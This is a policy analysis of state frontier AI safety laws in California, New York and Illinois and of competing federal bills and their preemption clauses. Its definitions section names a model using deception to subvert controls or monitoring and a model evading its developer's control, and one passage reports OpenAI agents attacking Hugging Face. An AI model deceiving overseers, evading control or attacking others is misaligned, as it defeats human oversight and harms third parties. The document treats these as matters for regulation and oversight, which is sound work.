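# State frontier AI safety laws as templates for federal legislation after an AI incident

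## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require

Three US states have enacted safety laws for the companies that train the most powerful AI models. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, and Illinois in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. The three laws share most of their definitions and many whole sentences. Congress has passed nothing similar, although a House draft of June 2026 closely follows the state provisions, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal* by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. Could Congress take its text from the states if an AI incident forced it to legislate within weeks?

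A state law can already govern the whole industry in practice. Developers offer the same models nationwide, and many will probably follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as Dunne argues in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a "de facto national compliance standard." As of December 2026, no federal statute imposes these duties. In November, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker was still asking the incoming Congress for federal AI safety rules, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* (2026).

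A federal law would also have to settle how far it preempts, or displaces, the state laws. Congress can set a floor that states may exceed, as it does with the minimum wage, or a ceiling that they may not. Some state laws also preempt local rules. California's SB 53 overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk if a city or county adopted them in 2025 or later (full text archived online in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Illinois likewise reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

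### Which models, companies and risks the laws cover

All three laws define a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, produces general-purpose output and can be adapted to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so splitting training into stages does not keep a model below the threshold.

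A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or has started to. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in gross revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the New York law doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build on other people's models. The near-identical definitions in California and Illinois exclude them too, so a bank that runs its customer service chatbot on an OpenAI model has nothing to file under any of the three laws.

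Several provisions concern model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns an input into an output. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes them as scaling the signals that pass between the neurons of a network. The laws treat the security of weights as a separate topic because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

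The laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage (not counting a fall in a company's share price), in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

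A critical safety incident, the event that a developer must report, is any of these:

- unauthorized access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test that someone designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

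Deception is the only type of incident that companies must report before anyone has been harmed. For example, if a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model and did nothing visible with it, none of the three laws would require the company to report the theft as an incident.

### The duties the three laws share

The central duty of a large frontier developer is to write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must address the same ten topics in each state. They include the thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations the developer applies, its use of outside assessors, its security for unreleased weights and its handling of models that only its own staff use. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

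Under all three laws, the developer writes its own commitments and can face a financial penalty for breaking them. None of the laws sets a maximum level of risk for a model, and no official approves the framework or the model's release. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly more demanding about what the developer writes. It requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while the California and Illinois texts require it to describe only how it "approaches" them.

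A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A smaller developer need only give its website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. Developers may put all this in a system card, the technical document that many of them already publish with a model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires the summaries to be machine-readable.

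A model that a company keeps for its own staff does not need a report, because the requirement applies only when a model is released. Instead, the laws require a large developer to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. It must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

Frontier developers of any size may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements they made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. They may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain each redaction as far as those concerns permit and keep the unredacted text for five years.

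The laws' deadlines differ most for incident reporting. In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. Illinois allows 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a long internal investigation does not postpone the deadline. New York also allows 72 hours, but its text gives two starting points, a reasonable belief and a formal determination, and does not specify which one governs. Anyone borrowing New York's wording would be wise to specify one. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police.

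The report can consist of the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a short, plain description. Members of the public may file reports too. All three states exempt developers' incident reports from their public records laws, and the public instead gets an anonymized, aggregated summary each year. California's first summary is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

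California and Illinois protect whistleblowers, but New York's final RAISE Act leaves out such protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under the California and Illinois laws, a frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for disclosing a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent such a disclosure. The protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so other staff must rely on the states' general whistleblower statutes. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for disclosures, send monthly updates to the person who made the disclosure, and pass disclosures to officers and directors every quarter.

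California gives the employee more help in court. Once an employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. The court may award attorney's fees and order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. In AGORA's text of the law, the whistleblower chapter also has its own, broader definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a theft of model weights even if it causes only property damage.

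Only the state attorney general can sue for the main civil penalties, and only large frontier developers can owe them. A smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under these provisions. All three states penalize large developers for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or breaching their own frameworks. Illinois, the only one of the three to require a yearly outside audit, also penalizes failing to have one done. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe it.

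### Where the laws differ

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amendments March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
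| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline for imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
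| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ownership filing | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| General rulemaking power | No | Yes | No |

California's law is the only one in force as of December 2026. Illinois's incident reporting, whistleblower and ownership filing rules take effect at the start of 2027, and its framework and audit requirements take effect in 2028.

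Those filings are the closest that any of the three laws comes to requiring a license. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the administrative costs. The statement lists the company's names, offices, contacts and owners. A privately held company must name everyone who holds 5 percent or more, or who held that much in the past five years. A publicly traded company must name only holders of 50 percent or more, and many such companies will have none. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid costs.

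New York's rulemaking power could matter more. The New York State Senate's text lets the new office issue regulations to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements, including information that developers would provide after an incident. The office could ask for details missing from the brief initial report without a new vote in the legislature. California has no equivalent. Its Department of Technology reviews the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year, starting by January 2027, but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

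Illinois is the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Each year a large developer must hire an outside auditor with demonstrated competence, including access to people who know frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted material, but the developer can require the auditor to read it on the premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and transparency rules, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit measures compliance with the rules and the developer's own framework, and does not certify that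 a model is safe.

All three legislatures also prepared for a federal law. Cal OES and the New York office may each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting rules are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that follows those federal rules then satisfies the state reporting duty, though it must still send New York copies of the reports. In Illinois, complying with a designated federal law can replace complying with the whole state act, but only if the federal law requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A federal statute copied word for word from California's SB 53 would fail that condition because SB 53 requires no audits, and its 15-day reporting deadline would probably disqualify it in New York as well.

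## The case for turning the state rules into one national standard

Those substitution rules matter only if the state laws survive. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, want Congress to enact most of the same duties and stop states from enforcing their own versions. On June 4, 2026, they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Seven weeks later they introduced a bill limited to frontier AI, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

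According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, Trahan's office wrote that the June draft would leave the California, New York and Illinois laws "federalized" because their standards "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level." Legally, that is still preemption, because the state laws would lose their force and a federal law would impose similar duties. The states would keep part of the enforcement, though. Under the FRONTIER Act, a state attorney general who opts in receives the incident reports that companies send to the federal government and can sue for the federal penalties. The state's case pauses if the US Attorney General takes up the same violations.

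### One rulebook for duties that companies already have

Large developers have had to follow California's law, SB 53, since January 2026, and the federal text would ask them for many of the same documents. A company that has already written a frontier AI framework for California could reuse most of it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, finds that some of the June draft's transparency provisions are "lifted almost verbatim" from SB 53. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, supports a federal law but not the draft as written. Supporters can point to nearly a year of practice under the California law if opponents raise the usual objection to a new federal regulation, that nobody knows whether companies can comply with it.

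A single law would also remove some duplication. From January 2027, one incident could require reports to three states on two deadlines, and New York and Illinois will each require their own ownership statement. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours and file one ownership statement with the same office. Having a single reporting requirement would help most during an incident, when the people who can explain what happened are probably also trying to contain it.

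The sponsors worry more about the laws that other states might pass. In a joint op-ed quoted in Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), they warned of "dozens of different legal regimes." When they introduced the FRONTIER Act, Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard to build on," according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework must be "a unifying, preemptive statute" because a patchwork of digital rules is costly and confusing.

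Too many disclosure laws could hurt the public as well as the companies. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher quoted in Reason in 2025, said that 50 state transparency laws could "actually make models less legible." If each state asked for a slightly different account of the same model, readers would have trouble telling a change in a company's practices from a difference in the states' questions.

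State frontier AI laws do not yet form a patchwork. According to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), the worry "bears little resemblance to reality," because the states that have acted are in effect setting national standards. The three current laws are similar enough to support that view, so the argument for uniformity is mostly a prediction that future state laws will diverge. It is more convincing for audits than for transparency, because a second state that required audits, as Illinois does, could easily set different qualifications for auditors.

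### National risks and federal capacity

A theft of model weights in California could lead to a cyberattack on a hospital in Ohio. Ohio has no frontier AI law, so its residents depend on rules that another state wrote and can repeal. In their op-ed, the sponsors objected to letting protections "exist only in a handful of states," and that objection applies even if a patchwork of differing state laws never appears.

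Events in 2026 also showed that the federal government will act on frontier risks even without a suitable law. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws. Trahan wrote that the announcement persuaded her to support the bill. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from a related model, Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from public use. Bullock takes no position on whether the decision was wise, but objects that the government made it hastily, using powers not designed for AI and without due process for the company.

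The FRONTIER Act would replace that improvisation with a procedure. If a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. None of the three state laws contains a similar power. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the company could demand a hearing. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed, and the company could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of such a risk in any other way.

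Bullock makes a more general argument about capacity. AI may have extremely serious national security implications within ten years, and possibly within two, in which case governments will probably need to regulate it heavily. Most of that work would fall to the federal government, which is constitutionally responsible for national security and has far more staff, money and expertise than any state. Bullock concludes that Congress should start building an agency now, because an agency can't acquire the necessary skill in days or even months.

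Bullock's argument supports using the state texts as a template, and its last step supports doing so before an incident. Congress could pass a statute copied from them within weeks, but the office in charge of it would still have to hire people, write rules and license auditors.

Federal agencies also have access to classified information. A recent executive order called for a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test the offensive cyber capabilities of frontier models before release. A state emergency office has no comparable source of intelligence about what foreign hackers can already do, so it has less basis for judging how much a given model would help them.

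Bullock emphasizes rulemaking most. SB 53 sets no minimum quality for a developer's framework. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published a framework that Bullock calls "barebones" and that describes its practices only in general terms. Bullock sees no realistic way for California to require more. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department regulate the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of frameworks. The FRONTIER Act goes further and requires the new Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements for them within 180 days.

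Audits depend on rulemaking even more. The Illinois law gives no agency explicit power to clarify the requirements for auditors, and developers choose and pay their own. Bullock expects auditors to compete by demanding less of developers, until only the distant threat of a lawsuit discourages a company from hiring one that approves everything. Federal regulators could counter this by controlling who may work as an auditor. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the organization's license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer then failed to make.

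New York is a partial exception, since its new office can issue regulations. Bullock doubts, for practical and constitutional reasons, that a state financial services department could supervise California software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could. That may be right, but it is untested because the office doesn't begin work until 2027.

All of this assumes a competent and willing federal agency. Bullock concedes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety. Funding is also uncertain. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that a proposed federal testing requirement would bind companies only "in proportion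 to CAISI's capacity." It adds that with roughly five frontier companies to assess, government staff might do the job faster and more independently than a private auditing industry that doesn't exist yet.

Bullock replies that an oversight law is worth having even if the first officials in charge run it badly, because later ones could use it once the political mood changes. That argument works well for a federal law that adds to state law. It weakens as Congress displaces more state law, because the states can't fill the gap while federal officials neglect the law.

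### The June clause preempted too much

Bullock would accept one-to-one preemption, in which federal law replaces only the state rules for which it has a direct equivalent. Stronger federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk would replace the state versions, and all other state rules would stay. Bullock calls this "a very reasonable compromise" and predicts that most AI safety advocates who opposed the draft would support it or become neutral if its preemption were clearly that narrow.

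For three years, the Great American AI Act would instead have preempted any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." It exempted "post-deployment activities" and generally applicable laws, such as fraud statutes. It defined development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including setting training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds for release.

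Some commentators thought this would affect only the three frontier laws and others like them, but Bullock thinks a court would probably disagree. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating," so judges would have to compare it with similar wording. It is narrower than "relating to," which would cover any state law with a connection to AI, but broader than "expressly regulates," the wording of the federal spam email law. Under that wording, a state law is preempted only if it openly names the forbidden subject. Bullock expects judges to ask what a state law does in practice, whatever its wording.

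The Supreme Court took that approach in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. Federal law barred the states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California instead banned the sale of certain pig meat, and the Court held that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses." By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid the June clause by writing a rule about releasing a chatbot if companies could realistically comply only by training the model differently.

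On that reading, the clause would have displaced a good deal of law that has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Bullock's list of near-certain casualties includes these:

- Texas's ban on developing AI systems with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes;
- California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data;
- Colorado's SB 189, the lighter replacement for its law on algorithmic bias;
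- some California privacy regulations on automated decisions.

The draft might also have preempted state laws on children's use of chatbots, such as Idaho's. Roll Call reported that Trahan's office said in its own summary that the draft would preempt AB 2013 and part of a California law on labeling AI-generated content, which is part of the evidence against a one-to-one reading.

Bullock was more concerned about laws that do not exist yet. State legislators meant the 2025 and 2026 laws as a foundation and will probably pass stricter ones as models become more capable. The June clause would have blocked such laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029. Preemption would have expired after three years, but so would CAISI's authority under the act. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it "net-negative as written."

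### The July clause comes close to a one-to-one trade

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, in the July text that preceded Trahan's November revisions, abandons the broad category of "development." It says that no state may adopt or enforce a requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in any of three subject areas:

- **Risk transparency:** what a developer discloses about its policies for catastrophic risks, its tests for them, or related features of a model.
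- **Third-party auditing:** outside assessment, certification or verification of how a developer handles catastrophic risks, including any access it must give an assessor.
- **Incident reporting:** a developer's reports to government about safety or security incidents involving an AI model, and about other events that bear on its potential for catastrophic harm.

States keep their generally applicable laws and their rules on government purchasing and use of AI. They may also protect minors from AI harms and regulate companies that deploy AI systems, as long as the deployment rules impose no substantive duties on developers about training, evaluation or release.

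This answers most of Bullock's objection. Child safety laws are now explicitly protected. AB 2013 and the Colorado law appear to survive because they do not concern catastrophic risk. The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois should survive too, since they govern how a company treats its employees and fall into none of the three areas. A state could also pass a new law requiring developers to secure their model weights to a set standard, because such a requirement is not a disclosure, an audit or a report. But the state would have trouble checking compliance, since it could not require an outside audit or ask for documentation of the company's safeguards against catastrophic risk.

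The incident reporting clause is still broader than the federal reporting duty. It refers to any "AI model" and to anyone who builds or owns one, while the federal duty covers only frontier models. A state law requiring reports of serious malfunctions in smaller models could therefore be preempted with no federal requirement to replace it. A court might limit the clause to frontier models because its heading contains the word "frontier," but the sponsors could settle the point by adding the word to the text.

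The word "new" causes a bigger problem because the bill does not define it. If it means obligations that a state creates after the federal law passes, California could go on enforcing SB 53, and companies would have to follow two sets of rules. If it means obligations beyond the federal ones, a state could enforce an exact copy of the federal rules. The sponsors plainly intend to displace the existing laws, since they speak of a uniform national standard and the bill bars states from enforcing their requirements as well as adopting them. Anyone reusing this clause in an emergency should delete "new" or define it.

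Timing is also a problem, because Section 9 has no delayed start and would take effect the day the president signed the bill. Developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework and arrange their first audit, and the government would have 180 days to set up its incident reporting system. If Section 9 displaces SB 53, the country could spend months after an incident with fewer working safety rules than it had before. In *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes independent audits, praised the bill but asked Congress not to preempt state laws "until their federal replacements are ready."

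The July clause, Section 9, has no expiry date either, so it would bind the states until Congress changed it, whereas the broader June clause would have lapsed after three years. This only partly addresses Bullock's worry about future state laws, because a state that devised a better audit in 2029 could not require it. Bullock still called the revised bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction," while noting some remaining flaws. The quotation comes from a collection of praise that Trahan's office assembled, but it is a large change from seven weeks earlier, when Bullock thought the draft would do more harm than good.

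### Where Anthropic and OpenAI stand

Anthropic supported the recent state transparency laws but now considers transparency insufficient. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory independent evaluation and government power to block dangerous models. It opposed preempting state law unless Congress passed something at least as strong as that proposal, and said preemption should be "surgical," leaving child safety and consumer protection to the states.

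The company then turned these ideas into a bill and shared it privately with a few congressional offices. Politico obtained the text and published it on October 16, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the companies they evaluated if the payment did not depend on the results. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls would cause harm on the scale SB 53 treats as catastrophic. The bill would also preempt some state AI laws.

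Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the preemption in the company's draft bill as a trade. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argued that common federal standards for disclosing test results and reporting incidents make sense if the national policy is stronger and broader than what states can achieve separately. Under the draft, states would keep their whistleblower laws, protections for children and common law on liability. Ambiguous wording would be interpreted in the states' favor, a useful rule that Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act lacks. Cimino also said that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any AI law that does not constrain regulation.

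Safety advocates objected that Anthropic was offering too little in exchange. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it arguably made a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. One problem was the risk threshold, which Cimino said came directly from California law. In SB 53, that threshold determines which risks a company must plan for and write about, so a high figure mainly limits paperwork. In Anthropic's bill, it determined when the government could block a model, so officials would have had to show that a disaster of that size was imminent. Cimino agreed that it was probably time to re-evaluate the threshold. He also promised to revise the preemption wording so that states clearly kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating companies' ability to shut down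 their models.

In late November, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a federal law should be primarily a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That position leaves room for narrow preemption but falls short of a single national standard. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published an essay calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. As Parekh notes, the essay gave government no role in enforcing those limits, so it offers little support to either side of the argument over preemption.

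## The case for a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws in place

Amodei prefers a federal floor, which is close to what many defenders of the state laws have wanted since before the first House draft appeared. Congress would copy the state duties into federal law but leave out anything like Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act. California could keep enforcing SB 53, and any state could require more than the federal law does. Companies would still have to meet the federal duties even if every state repealed its own.

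The federal government's advantages don't depend on preemption. The Commerce Department could license auditors, consult classified intelligence about foreign hackers and suspend a dangerous model while SB 53 stayed in force. So the dispute is about whether the states would still contribute anything useful once a federal law existed.

### What the states would still contribute

State rules changed quickly in their first year. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires no audits. Illinois added an audit requirement in July 2026. Seventeen days later, the House text of the FRONTIER Act included a yearly compliance audit on much the same terms. If Congress had blocked new state laws in 2025, the federal drafters would have had no state audit law to work from.

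States also abandoned ideas that a national statute passed in 2024 might have locked in. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a California state senator, had earlier written SB 1047, a bill with liability for AI developers that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. By July 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), bills in California, New York and Michigan had moved away from that kind of liability. New York's bill would still have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, but the final law has no such ban.

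This argument is strongest against a federal law that reproduces SB 53, because SB 53 gives no agency general power to update its duties. It is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which would require the new Under Secretary to review the minimum requirements for frameworks every year. But the July bill lets the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold, not lower it. Suppose that in 2028 a company trains a model with half the computing power of today's threshold, and the model is just as useful for making biological weapons as larger ones. Federal regulators could not extend the law to it. Section 9 would also stop a state from making the developer disclose its tests or hire an auditor, so both regulators and states would have to wait for Congress to act. If the federal law were only a minimum, California's legislature could lower its own threshold.

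A second enforcer matters most when federal officials don't want to enforce the law. CSIS notes that the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI because it feared that overregulation would slow development. Officials with the same view could run the new federal program. Under a federal minimum, California's attorney general could still sue a large developer for breaking its own framework, whatever the Commerce Department did. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that state lawmakers had been "a backstop for tech accountability" while Congress stalled. That backstop is modest, since California caps its penalty at $1 million per violation.

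A floor would also make drafting mistakes less harmful, which is a large advantage for a bill that Congress might pass within weeks of an incident. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act spent seven weeks revising its preemption clause and still left the word "new" undefined. If a hurried federal reporting rule had a gap, the state rules would still apply. They would also apply during the months in which the Commerce Department hired staff and wrote regulations, so signing the bill would not suspend companies' existing duties.

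Congress would have to state in the statute that stricter state laws remain in force. Otherwise, courts could find that the federal law displaces state rules that conflict with it or obstruct its purpose, even if it never mentions preemption. The usual solution is a savings clause, which lets states keep and strengthen their own rules. The federal minimum wage law has one. SB 53 doesn't provide a model, because its clause on local governments overrides their rules. Copying that clause and replacing "city" and "county" with "state" would prevent states from setting stricter rules.

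### Who has asked for a floor

Much of the support for a federal minimum began as opposition to preemption. On May 21, 2026, two weeks before the House draft came out, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) published a letter to Trahan from a coalition of advocacy groups. The groups had spent a year fighting attempts by the industry and the Trump administration to override state AI laws. They were "deeply troubled" that Trahan was negotiating with Obernolte and urged Trahan to reject any deal that preempted those laws.

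After the draft appeared, Sacha Haworth, the project's executive director, complained that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Haworth added that it traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return." That overstates the case, because the draft would have created federal duties on transparency, incident reporting and audits. The complaint is fairer for California, which already had transparency and incident reporting rules and would have gone three years without new ones in exchange for federal versions of its own.

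Carson called the preemption a "generational mistake," and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against it in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. A column in MASSterList, a Massachusetts politics newsletter, describes one in which "Amazing Grace" plays over headlines about chatbots and suicide and viewers are asked to call Trahan. Carson conceded in a newspaper op-ed that the draft kept generally applicable laws and many state rules that apply after deployment, but argued that this was not enough. Some of Trahan's constituents also objected, and Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) describes their reaction as a preview of what awaits other liberal Democrats who make such deals.

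The July bill addressed part of this criticism. It explicitly leaves problems such as chatbots that harm children to the states, so the advertisement would be a poor argument against it. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had opposed the June draft because it would have barred even light state rules on transparency and evaluation. According to a statement on Capitol Releases, the group later endorsed the FRONTIER Act, and Trahan's office attributed the endorsement to the narrower preemption. At least one critic, then, objected mainly to how much state law the draft displaced and could accept a ceiling on catastrophic risk rules, a compromise the coalition's letter did not allow for.

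State officials have an obvious interest in a floor, but there is less public evidence of what they would accept. Pritzker has asked Congress for federal safety rules, which could be either a floor or a narrow ceiling. Hashim notes that Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, criticized Anthropic's October draft. That draft would have preempted some state laws, but it had other weaknesses too, so the criticism alone doesn't show that Bores supports a floor. State attorneys general have the most authority to lose, because only they can sue for the main penalties in the three laws.

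The statutes are better evidence of what the legislatures wanted. All three let federal rules stand in for state duties only if the federal rules are about as strict, so a weak federal law leaves the state rules as they were.

### The two House proposals of November 19

Two groups of House members published competing plans on the same day. One group, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Celeste Maloy (R-UT) and Don Beyer (D-VA), outlined the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (SAFE AI Act). The bill would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and be more transparent. It would also create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

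Rep. Sara Jacobs described the plan as "a floor – not a ceiling" that would let states adopt stronger protections, according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy said it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own." Maloy's support shows that a floor can appeal to Republicans who don't want Congress to override their state legislatures. The plan also includes an emergency power over models, so Congress can create such a power without displacing state law.

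In November, Beyer said the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act were still taking advice on its text. They published a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Congress could examine the draft now, though a discussion draft is not yet an introduced bill.

Trahan's proposal was an update to the FRONTIER Act. The November 19 release, carried by Targeted News Service, contained a section-by-section summary, with the full bill text to follow. The July bill had already left child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states, but readers can't determine from a summary how much more authority states would keep under the update.

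Both camps think Congress should act urgently. Trahan, Obernolte, Beyer and Jacobs were among ten members who wrote to House leaders in September, after OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. They wanted Congress to respond to such "warning shots before true catastrophes occur" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). On December 1, Trahan argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters had backed AI guardrails in the midterm elections and that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver them.

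### How one report could satisfy two governments

A federal minimum would mean overlapping federal and state duties, but the substitution rule in SB 53 could reduce the overlap in incident reporting. Cal OES would designate the federal rules by regulation. To qualify, those rules must be about as strict as California's and be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but they don't have to require reports to California.

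A developer that wants to follow the federal reporting rules instead of California's declares this to Cal OES. From then on, breaking the federal rules also violates California law, so the state could also enforce them. If the federal government weakened the rules so much that they no longer qualified, Cal OES would have to revoke their designation, and California's own reporting rules would apply again.

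If Congress enacted the duties in the July FRONTIER Act without Section 9, a developer that lost control of a model would have to report to the Under Secretary within 72 hours. California could accept that report in place of a state report, because its ordinary deadline is 15 days, as long as the federal law also matched the states' 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. New York could do the same but would still receive a copy. Illinois could treat compliance with the federal law as compliance with its whole act, because the July bill would require large developers to commission an independent audit every year.

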